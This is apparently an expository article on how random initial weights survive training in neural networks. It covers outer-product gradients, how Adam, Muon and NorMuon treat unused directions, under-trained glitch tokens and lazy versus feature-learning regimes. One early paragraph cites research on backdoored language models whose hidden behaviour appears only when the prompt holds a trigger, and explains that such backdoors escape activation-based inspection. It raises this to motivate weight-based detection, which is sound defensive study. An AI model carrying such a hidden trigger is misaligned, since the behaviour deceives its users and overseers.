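# Leftover random weights and unreachable activation directions in trained neural networks

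## What a trained weight matrix contains

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers, and most of the arithmetic in a layer is a matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies a vector x of n numbers by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b (the bias), which gives y = Wx + b. A nonlinear function then usually acts on each entry of y. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors that pass between layers are the network's activations. The entries of W and b are the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

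Before training, engineers fill W with random numbers. They typically draw each entry independently, with mean zero and variance about 1/n, so that y has roughly the same scale as x regardless of the layer's width. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for example, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) drew the weights of a network of width 256 from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.6/√256, or about 0.0375, and then rescaled them.

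Gradient descent changes W from its initial random draw in many small steps. At each step, a program computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, a number that scores the network's errors on some training examples. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training runs also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor just below one at each step. Neither rule erases the initial draw, so the trained matrix equals the initial matrix, possibly shrunk, plus what the updates added. The updates outweigh or cancel the initial draw in some directions but may barely change it in others. The initialization residue is the part of W that is still the initial draw, possibly shrunk.

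In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this vector as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Later layers read from the stream through their own weight matrices. Because the sum is linear, multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the direct linear effect of the first on the second, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. Most transformers also apply layer normalization before a layer reads the stream. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned gains and usually offsets. One can fold it into the neighbouring weights, except for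 the division, because the standard deviation varies with the input.

The singular value decomposition is the standard way to break a matrix into simpler parts. It writes W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values σᵢ are non-negative and in descending order. Each term multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, including a matrix of random numbers.

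### Why read weights without a dataset

Most research on the insides of neural networks studies activations. A researcher runs the network on a dataset, records the activation vectors and looks for patterns in them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The findings therefore depend on the dataset. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, explain why this can be a problem in practice. Developers often release a language model's weights without its full training data, and the model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger string. If the researcher's dataset lacks the trigger, the recorded activations will not show the backdoor. *Weight Oracles* (2026) makes the more general point that finding a hidden behaviour through activations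 requires knowing which inputs to try.

Activations can also reflect structure in the dataset that the network doesn't use. A post from the research group Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describes a hypothetical network that receives two numbers which, in the data, always fall on some complicated curve. Even if the network treats the two numbers as unrelated, anyone who studies its activations will find the curve in them, and may mistake a fact about the data for part of the mechanism.

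Weights stay the same whatever the input. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, liken them to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, and Turner and colleagues describe the goal of interpreting weights as an account of the computation that holds in every context. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) takes the comparison literally by giving a language model a network's weights as text, with no means of running the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explanations built on a dataset may fail on unfamiliar inputs, but that one could plausibly use the weights to prove bounds on a layer's output by measuring how much of the weights an explanation leaves out. They concede that in deeper models their method starts from directions supplied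 by sparse autoencoders, so it still depends on a dataset.

A commenter on the Apollo Research post doubts that weights alone could ever settle questions of safety. The commenter argues that someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B could not judge its safety without knowing what A and B are, and that identical weights might be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. This objection is about meaning, but inputs also matter mechanically, because whether a part of W does anything depends on which vectors can reach the layer.

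Reading a trained weight matrix W like a compiled program assumes that training put each number there, as a compiler puts in each instruction, and that each number does something when the network runs. Practitioners usually assume less. Voss and colleagues mostly look at the largest weights, which still treats size as a guide to importance, and they admit that they do not know how much the long tail of small ones matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the stronger assumption one weight at a time, in transformers whose training forced most weights to zero. An explanation of a weight passes only if it accounts for the weight's effect and is not so broad that it would pass trivially.

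Under this assumption, parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into simple pieces, has to account for all of the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) requires the pieces to add up exactly to the original parameters, with an extra term for whatever the simple pieces miss. Any random or idle material in W must therefore go into either the pieces or the extra term. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption, arguing that many parameters take no part in the computation and hide the structure of those that do.

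### Learned or random, used or unused

Words such as "random", "noise" and "unused" tend to blur two questions about a component of a trained weight matrix W: whether training produced it or it is left over from the random initialization, and whether it changes any output. A component here is any matrix that one can subtract from W, often a single term of the form uvᵀ. The questions are about components rather than individual entries because one entry can be the sum of a learned number and a random one.

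The answers are independent of each other, so there are four cases.

| | Changes some output | Changes no output |
|---|---|---|
| Training wrote it | The weights through which window detectors excite a car detector in an image classifier | Weights that training fitted to a signal which an earlier layer later stopped sending |
| Left from the initial draw | A random layer, frozen at the start, that feeds a trained layer | Random weights that respond only to a direction no input ever takes |

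*Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks* (2018) studies networks in which many of the weights stay fixed at random values while the rest are trained. The signal passes through the fixed weights just as it does through the trained ones.

A weight counts as "used" here if it affects the network's outputs, even if it doesn't improve the loss. Turner and colleagues measure these two properties separately. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the outputs, and helpfulness is whether removing it makes the loss better or worse. The distinction matters for the interference weights described in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025). When a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, training produces connections between unrelated features, and these connections either worsen the loss or fail to improve it. An interference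 weight that changes the output, even for the worse, belongs in the upper left cell.

Calling a component "unused" requires specifying a range of inputs, since a component may have no effect on the output for a million test sentences and still affect it for the next one. A component is inert only if it changes no output on any permitted input. The permitted inputs are all arrays of pixel values within the allowed range for an image classifier, and all token sequences that fit the context window for a language model. Testing them all is infeasible even for tiny models. The one that Turner and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible full-length sequences has 3,700 digits. Showing that a component is inert therefore requires an argument from the network's structure.

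Algebra can sometimes show that a component of a weight matrix is inert. In the bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues study, each output is a product of two weighted sums of the inputs, which equals xᵀQx for an input vector x and a square matrix Q. Any such Q splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part contributes exactly zero for every x because its terms cancel in pairs. Training alters the antisymmetric part whenever it alters the weights that determine Q, but changes to that part never affect the output. A component can also be inert because it sends its result in a direction that has no effect on any later layer.

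A trained weight matrix W is the sum of its random initial weights and the changes made by training. Separating the two is easy only for someone who has the initial weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that these are public for the Pythia family of language models. For most models they are not, so researchers have only W.

### A two-by-two example

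For example, a layer might have two inputs, two outputs and no bias. The layer before it computes a single number t = ReLU(s) from the network's input s and sends t to both inputs, so x = (t, t). The task is to output 4t and 2t. If the weight matrix W starts with the random rows (0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and plain gradient descent without weight decay runs until the outputs are right, the trained matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). Its outputs are 3t + t = 4t and 0 + 2t = 2t, as required.

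The entries of W do not reliably show how each output depends on each input, because every input that can occur has the form (t, t). W, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), is the sum of A, with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). B multiplied by (t, t) is zero for every t, so A − B, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 0), gives the same outputs as W on all these inputs. Judging by the entries of W, the first output relies mainly on the first input, at three to one, and the second output does not depend on the first input at all. Judging by the entries of A − B, the first output relies mainly on the second input, and the second output does not depend on the second input at all.

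Because the two inputs are always equal, any matrix with rows (2 + p, 2 − p) and (1 + q, 1 − q) would give the same outputs as W. The task fixes only the row sums, 4 and 2, and leaves p and q free. Two of W's four degrees of freedom therefore have no effect on the outputs, although changing any single entry alone would change an output. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, each independent linear relation that always holds among a layer's inputs frees as many parameters as the layer has outputs.

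The values of p and q in the trained matrix are 1 and −1, exactly as in the random draw. Gradient descent never changed them, because each update to W is a column of numbers multiplied by the transposed input, and the input was always a multiple of (1, 1). B is therefore left over from initialization, and it has no effect on the output for such inputs. It still contributes 4 to the sum of squared entries of W, which is 14. The singular value decomposition does not separate B from the rest of W. The singular values are about 3.26 and 1.84, and the leading input direction lies about 17 degrees from (1, 1), so both terms of the decomposition mix B with the part of W that affects the output.

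The training span of a layer is the linear subspace spanned by the inputs the layer received during training. Here it is the line through the origin and (1, 1), and a single training example with t > 0 is enough to span it. The reachable set contains every activation vector that a permitted network input can produce at that layer. Since ReLU never outputs a negative number, this set is only half of the line, the points (t, t) with t ≥ 0. The reachable span is the smallest linear subspace that contains the reachable set, which here is the whole line. A matrix that sends every reachable vector to zero also sends the reachable span to zero, so checking the span is enough to show that B is inert.

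The training span and the reachable span coincide here, but they can differ. Suppose the network has a second input u, and the earlier layer sends x = (t + u, t − u). If u was zero in every training example, training goes exactly as before and ends at the same W, with the same B inside it. Once users can set u to other values, the reachable span is the whole plane, and the outputs become 4t + 2u and 2t − 2u. The response to u comes entirely from the random draw. B now affects the outputs even though its numbers haven't changed, so it is impossible to tell from W alone whether B is used.

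A different training history could have produced exactly the same W. If u had varied early in training, gradient descent would have adjusted p and q to suit it. The earlier layer's weight on u could then have fallen to zero, leaving B learned but unused.

Bushnaq and colleagues treat the bias as one more column of W, fed by an extra input that always equals 1. The augmented inputs in the first version of the example are then (1, t, t), which span a plane in three dimensions as soon as t takes two different values. Real activations are noisy and rarely lie exactly on a line. If u varies around zero by 0.001, the training span is formally the whole plane, because a span includes every direction that occurs at all, yet B shifts the outputs by only 0.002. In practice, one has to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as empty. Bushnaq and colleagues base that threshold on how large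 a change in the network's behaviour one is willing to treat as noise.

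## Why training changes weights only along directions the inputs occupy

In the two-by-two example, gradient descent did not change B because every update was a column vector multiplied by the transposed input, and all the inputs lay on one line. The same argument applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, regardless of the loss or the number of surrounding layers.

### The gradient as a sum of outer products

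Suppose a layer receives the vector x from one training example and computes y = Wx + b. The loss depends on W only through y. Let δ be the layer's error vector, whose entry δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, obtains δ from the layers above. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount h raises yᵢ by h·xⱼ and changes no other output of the layer, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ. As a matrix, these derivatives form the outer product δxᵀ. For a batch of n examples, the gradient is the sum

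G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ.

A transformer applies the same matrix at every position in a text, so there the sum runs over positions as well as texts.

If a direction v is perpendicular to every training input, each term of Gv contains the factor xₖᵀv, which is zero, so Gv = 0 regardless of the size of the errors. A step of plain gradient descent replaces W with W − ηG, where η is the learning rate, so it leaves Wv unchanged. After any number of steps, Wv = W₀v, where W₀ is the initial random matrix. Adding weight decay shrinks Wv without changing its direction. Any other vector outside the span of the training inputs is the sum of a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it, and the gradient steps change only the response to the part inside.

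*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, linear regression with more coefficients than examples. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit such data exactly. Gradient descent can only add combinations of the inputs to the random starting coefficients, so it ends at the exact fit closest to where it started.

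The leftover part of the weights can matter a good deal when an input lies outside the span of the training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) makes this point for linear classifiers, and Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version for networks with one hidden layer. They train the first layer by gradient descent, hold the second fixed, and assume that the data leave ℓ of the d input dimensions empty. At any point in the data's subspace where k of the m hidden neurons are active, the gradient of the output with respect to the input has a component perpendicular to that subspace with length at least √(kℓ/2md), with high probability. With half the neurons active and half the dimensions empty, this bound is about 0.35. When the empty dimensions sufficiently outnumber the neurons, a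 small step into them can change the predicted class. Smaller initial weights weaken the effect, as expected if the random initial weights cause it.

The same argument applies to the outputs. If a combination of outputs u never receives error, so that uᵀδ = 0 for every example, then uᵀG = 0 and uᵀW keeps its initial value. That combination still depends on every input exactly as it did before training, even on inputs that were used constantly in training.

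The last layer of a language model has such a combination. It holds one row of weights per vocabulary token and scores each token by taking the dot product of its row with the final hidden vector h. Under the usual loss, a token's error is its predicted probability, minus one if it is the correct token. Since the probabilities sum to one, the errors sum to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) concludes that gradients from this layer can move individual rows by any amount, but under plain gradient descent they never move the average row.

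### What each optimizer preserves

Few large models use plain gradient descent. The table shows what happens under the common alternatives, with weight decay switched off.

| Optimizer | Response to a direction perpendicular to all inputs | Output combination that never receives error | Weights on an input coordinate that is always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
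| Adam | Usually changed | Usually changed | Unchanged |
| Muon | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| NorMuon | Unchanged | Usually changed | Unchanged |

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past gradients. If every gradient sends v to zero, so does any weighted sum of them.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. This gives every weight a step of similar size, but because the divisor differs between weights, the update can have a component outside the training span.

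Suppose a layer's inputs always point along (2, 1). Each row of the gradient is then a multiple of (2, 1). Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step, after a standard correction for starting at zero, these averages equal the gradient and its square, so each entry becomes +1 or −1 and the row's update is (1, 1) up to sign and learning rate. This vector equals 0.6·(2, 1) − 0.2·(1, −2), so a tenth of its squared length lies along (1, −2), a direction no input occupies. On later steps, the gradient entries and their divisors both keep the two-to-one ratio, so every update stays along (1, 1).

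By the end of training, the row still holds its initial draw along (1, −2), plus a fixed fraction of what it learned along (2, 1). This addition is a by-product of training that doesn't serve the task or affect the row's output for inputs along (2, 1). In the earlier example, where inputs pointed along (1, 1), Adam would have preserved B perfectly, because it divides equal gradient entries by equal amounts. What Adam preserves therefore depends on how the inputs lie relative to the coordinate axes, which makes it hard to predict for a hidden layer.

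*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) finds that AdaGrad, an earlier optimizer that also divides each weight's gradient by a measure of the gradient's past size, reaches a solution that depends on the step size as well as the initialization. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a classification problem on which gradient descent makes no test errors, while Adam and AdaGrad do little better than guessing.

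Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the output-side effect in language models. Adam's divisors are smaller for the rows of rare tokens, so updates that would otherwise cancel do not, and the average row drifts. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average row reached 0.82 of the rows' average length. When they made all tokens share the same divisors and changed nothing else, the ratio was 0.03. Judging by this comparison, nearly all of the drift comes from the entrywise rescaling.

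Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, evens out the singular values of the momentum matrix M before each step. According to *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026), the exact form keeps the singular vectors of M and sets every nonzero singular value to one, leaving any zero singular values at zero. *Dion3* (2026) defines the operation as replacing UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ and says this gives the update full numerical rank. If M had a singular value of exactly zero and U and V included vectors for it, UVᵀ would change weights along directions that no input had occupied.

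Working implementations avoid the problem because they never compute the decomposition. They approximate it with the Newton–Schulz iteration, whose usual coefficients appear in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton--Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026). The iteration starts from X = M divided by its overall size, and five times replaces X with

(3.4445·I − 4.7750·XXᵀ + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²)X.

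Each term in the new X ends with the old X, so if Xv = 0, the new X also sends v to zero. Likewise, if uᵀX = 0, multiplying each term by uᵀ from the left gives zero. Each round maps a singular value σ to 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵, so zero singular values stay zero. Muon therefore preserves both properties, apart from rounding errors. NorMuon, a variant that *Dion3* also describes, then rescales each row of the update separately. This cannot make the update respond to v, but it does disrupt the cancellations between outputs that made uᵀX zero.

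If an input coordinate is always zero, the weights that multiply it never change under any optimizer in the table, because their gradient is exactly zero at every step. In Adam, both averages stay at zero, and the small constant added to the divisor keeps it positive, so the update is also zero.

### Tokens that never appear in training

A language model's embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token's vector is the same as multiplying the transposed table by an input with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. If a token never occurs in the training text, that token's coordinate in the input is always zero, so its vector receives no gradient.

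Such tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, separately from the model and often from different text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", one of a group of "glitch tokens" that make some models behave erratically. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use a model's weights to find under-trained tokens. For models with separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of their input vectors, reasoning that weight decay will have shrunk the untouched vectors or that these will still have their initial length, which is usually small. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the lowest-ranked 2% and count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

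The training data of the open model OLMo v1.7 7B are public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their ranking directly with the number of times each token occurred in training. They found that the ranking followed these counts over ten orders of magnitude. They tested all 49,575 tokens in the vocabulary and confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of those were in the lowest-ranked 2%.

The counts in other models fit the explanation. Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer was built from the same dataset as its training text, had only 14 confirmed tokens. GPT-J 6B and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other text. They had 200 and 103 confirmed tokens, compared with 49 and 67 in two GPT-2 models. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J 6B and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

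With tied embeddings, where one table serves as both input and output, training also changes the rows of tokens that never occur. The output layer gives every token some probability at every step, so even an unseen token receives an error. Training repeatedly pushes its row away from the hidden vectors, and the rows of all unseen tokens end up pointing in a similar direction, which Land and Bartolo use to find them. An unseen token's row in a tied model is therefore partly learned, and it encodes that the token never comes next. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) illustrates how strongly output errors dominate. After 10,000 steps of training OLMo-1B, the input table of the untied model had barely moved from its initialization, whereas the tied table already resembled an untied output table.

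In the largest survey of the question, *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched the embedding tables of 291 published language models for input rows shorter than 10⁻⁶ belonging to tokens that ordinary text can produce. None of the 101 tied models had any, but 67 of the 190 untied models did. In a sample of these tokens, 92% still had output rows of normal length, as expected if the output rows kept receiving error signals while only weight decay acted on the input rows.

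Liu and colleagues tested that explanation on the open model OLMoE-1B-7B. None of the tokens for its 251 near-zero rows occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data, and every token in the sample had a row with a length of at least 0.11. All but one of the 251 rows had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². These are about the lengths expected from the published learning-rate schedule if weight decay had multiplied each initial row by the same factor at every step and nothing else had changed it. The narrow range is persuasive evidence for the explanation, because even a few gradient updates would have made the lengths vary more.

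A cut-off of 10⁻⁶ misses untouched rows that have shrunk less. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports a cluster of about 936 tokens in OpenAI's open-weight model whose vectors have a length of about 2, far below the rest, and attributes it to the same cause. Some models, such as OLMo 2, exempt the embedding table from weight decay. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) reports that in OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter run, the typical entry of the table grew from 0.020 at initialization to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. An untouched row in that table would keep its initial random values, with entries of about 0.020, about an eighth of the typical size.

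Both kinds of untouched row can still affect the model, since a user can type the token. Liu and colleagues continued training the model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, which contains some tokens whose rows are near zero. These rows produced gradients so large that standard safeguards overflowed and discarded the updates on about 20% of steps.

"Glitch token" is a broader label than "untrained row". In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and counted any failure as a glitch. By that standard, 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8-27B are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. A model can easily miscount the letters of a token it has seen many times, so most of the tokens that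 Tang and colleagues flag are probably weak evidence of leftover initial weights.

### Low-rank targets in deep linear networks

Learning can stay inside a small subspace even when the inputs fill the whole space. The clearest results concern deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can only compute a linear function of its input, but its training has much of the complexity of ordinary networks, and mathematicians can analyze it exactly.

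In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) study L square matrices of width d, trained by gradient descent on squared loss so that their product matches a target matrix of rank r, where 2r is less than d. They assume the inputs have been rescaled to be uncorrelated and equally large in all directions. Each matrix starts as a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by a small number ε, so all its singular values equal ε.

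Under these assumptions, each weight matrix has a fixed set of perpendicular input directions and a fixed set of perpendicular output directions, settled before the first step, in which it splits into two blocks. A block of size 2r × 2r does all the learning. In the remaining d − 2r dimensions, the matrix only multiplies by a single number ρ, which starts at ε. With weight decay of strength λ, each step multiplies ρ by

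1 − ηλ − ηρ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾.

For three layers and ρ = 0.1, the last term is only 0.0001η. In a simulation with d = 30 and r = 3, six singular directions of the first matrix turned during training and the other 24 did not.

The size 2r comes from two conditions, each of which rules out up to r dimensions. With small initial weights, the first matrix's gradient G has a rank of about r, like the target. For a singular direction v of the initial matrix W₀ to remain a singular direction after an update, G must map v to zero, and the transposed gradient must map the matching output direction W₀v to zero. At least d − 2r dimensions satisfy both conditions, and the proof shows that they continue to do so in every layer and at every later step.

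The inputs fill the whole space, so the argument about perpendicular inputs does not apply here. Learning stays out of most directions because the target has low rank. The gradient still changes the leftover block slightly, because the target is zero there and the network's initial output is not quite zero. Yaras and colleagues also analyze a network with only r outputs, where this effect disappears in every layer except the last. After t steps, the leftover singular values in those earlier layers equal exactly ε(1 − ηλ)ᵗ, the initial value times the accumulated weight decay.

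*Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, lets each layer start at a different scale and uses the theorem to train much smaller equivalent networks. The group believes the result would hold for any small initialization but proves it only for orthogonal ones. In the 2023 paper, the group also says it believes the result extends to Adam. There is reason to doubt that it extends exactly, because the protected subspaces have no special relation to the coordinate axes on which Adam's rescaling depends.

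The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental, and Balzano and colleagues describe the theory of low-rank learning as almost entirely limited to linear networks. They show that in several image classifiers, including a vision transformer, the changes to a late weight matrix have a few large singular values and many that stay small. The 2026 paper finds that learning is concentrated in a small, stable subspace when the language model BERT is fine-tuned, but it examines small matrices added for fine-tuning rather than BERT's original weights. For a language model trained from scratch, the theorems suggest where to look for initialization residue but don't guarantee how much there is.

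### Faint directions and shifting inputs

Real inputs seldom leave a direction completely empty. Melamed and colleagues support their assumption about empty dimensions with two standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. In MNIST, with 784 numbers per image, 153 directions do. Most of the remaining directions still have a little variance, so the exact result does not apply to them.

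Gradient descent still leaves most of the initial draw in a faint direction, because it learns there slowly. For a single linear layer with squared loss and fixed inputs, the rate follows directly from the outer-product formula. Let v be one of the principal directions of the inputs, s² the mean square of the inputs along it, and W* the best-fitting matrix. After t steps,

Wv = (1 − ηs²)ᵗ W₀v + [1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ] W*v.

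The first term is the initialization residue and the second is what the layer has learned. How long the residue lasts depends on s². In CIFAR-10, the 98 strongest directions hold 90% of the variance, and their average variance is about 525 times that of the 2,856 weakest. When training such a layer has reduced the residue to 1% along an average strong direction, about 99% remains along an average weak one. Whether a direction counts as empty therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the data.

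Muon makes this gap much smaller. Each round of its iteration multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. A normalized singular value of 0.001 comes out at about 0.47, while a value of 1 comes out at about 0.70, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that sufficiently small singular values stay small, and *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (2026) shows that the output in that range is proportional to the input, as in gradient descent. Muon should therefore overwrite the initial random weights in many faint directions that gradient descent would leave nearly untouched, while preserving them in completely empty directions. Some of what it writes in the faint directions will be noise from the choice of training examples.

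In every layer but the first, the inputs also change during training because the layers below are still learning. Inputs can therefore occupy a direction early in training and stop occupying it later, as happened with u in one version of the two-by-two example, so that the weights learned along that direction remain but are unused.

A layer's inputs can change greatly during training. In OLMo 2, Nakatsuka and Kubo measured how much of the power of the residual stream entering the second layer came directly from the token's embedding. The share was 0.00 after 10,000 steps, 0.18 after 40,000 and 0.92 after 100,000, because the embedding table kept growing while weight decay shrank the scaling factors on the first layer's outputs. The second layer was therefore receiving very different inputs from those it had first trained on. Nakatsuka and Kubo did not check whether activations stopped occupying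 any particular direction, but Balzano and colleagues show that this can happen in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons at each step. In those networks, the last layer's activations gradually collapsed onto fewer directions.

Recording a layer's inputs at the end of training therefore does not recover its training span. Recording them at checkpoints saved during training recovers more of that span.

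## How far weights move from their starting values

The gradient formula shows which directions training can change in a weight matrix. How far the weights move in those directions determines how much of the trained matrix is left over from its random initialization. Theorists describe two extremes. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In the feature-learning regime, the hidden representations change substantially during training.

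### How tiny weight changes can fit the data

Let w be the vector of all the network's parameters, w₀ its initial value, and f(w, x) the output for an input x. For small changes in w,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The right-hand side is linear in w, though it can still be a complicated function of x. Every network follows this approximation closely for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if it follows the approximation to the end.

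Chizat and colleagues show that almost any network can be made lazy by multiplying its output by a large number α, provided the output starts near zero. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount, and over such a short distance the gradient ∇f hardly changes. For gradient descent with very small steps over a fixed training time, they prove that the weights move by an amount of order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the path they would have taken under the linear approximation.

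Suppose a network has two weights, a and w, which both start at 1, and its output is α(aw − 1)x. The target output is x. Gradient descent with small steps keeps the two weights equal. If α is 1, the product aw has to reach 2, so both weights end at about 1.41. If α is 100, aw has to reach only 1.01, and both weights end at about 1.005. The gradient of the output with respect to a is proportional to w, so it grows by 41% when α is 1 and by 0.5% when α is 100.

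Width can have the same effect without a large α. Suppose a network sums the contributions of m hidden neurons and divides by √m. At initialization the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, which keeps the output at order one. Training moves each neuron by only about 1/√m, but the resulting changes add up, so the output changes by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. Chizat and colleagues prove that such networks become lazy as m grows whenever the factor in front of the sum shrinks more slowly than 1/m. With a factor of exactly 1/m, the neurons keep moving substantially at any width.

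The standard tool for analysing this limit comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the output's gradients at two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

Θ measures how much a small gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. It generally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues prove that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, Θ approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw of starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The lower layers still contribute to learning in this limit, because the vanishingly small changes in each hidden activation together have a significant effect on the output.

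*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions behind these results, including infinite width, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and parameters that stay close to their initial values. No real training run meets all of them, so only measurement can show how well the lazy description fits a given network.

### When hidden representations change

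Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify all training set-ups in which the multiplier on each weight matrix, the variance of its initial entries and the learning rate scale as powers of the width. In some set-ups training becomes unstable as the width grows, and in others the network learns nothing. Each of the rest has an infinite-width limit in which either the hidden features change or a fixed kernel describes the training, but never both.

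With the usual initialization variance of 1/n, the learning rate has to shrink like 1/n to keep training stable, which leads to the kernel limit. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization (μP), which gives each layer the largest stable updates and so preserves feature learning at any width.

Yang and Hu illustrate the difference between the kernel limit and feature learning with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random. In the feature-learning networks, the cities separated from the states as the width increased. Yang and Hu call this a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of practice, since pretraining is useful only if the hidden features improve. They also note that the kernel result for the usual initialization holds only in the limit,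 and that real networks with this initialization do learn features.

### Why the choice of norm matters

Whether the weights of wide networks "don't move" depends on how one measures the movement. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, while the spectral norm is its largest singular value. For a random n × n matrix with entries of variance 1/n, the Frobenius norm is about √n and the spectral norm is about 2. The Frobenius norm is much larger because it combines all n singular values, which are broadly similar in size. A gradient from a single example is an outer product, which has only one nonzero singular value, so its two norms are equal.

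*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) shows that hidden features keep changing substantially at large width if the updates to each matrix have a spectral norm comparable to the matrix's own. The table gives the resulting sizes for a square hidden matrix. The Frobenius row assumes that the total change has only a few substantial singular values.

| Change relative to the initial matrix | Lazy regime | Feature-learning regime |
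|---|---|---|
| In spectral norm | Shrinks like 1/√n | Stays of order one |
| In Frobenius norm | Shrinks like 1/n | Shrinks like 1/√n |

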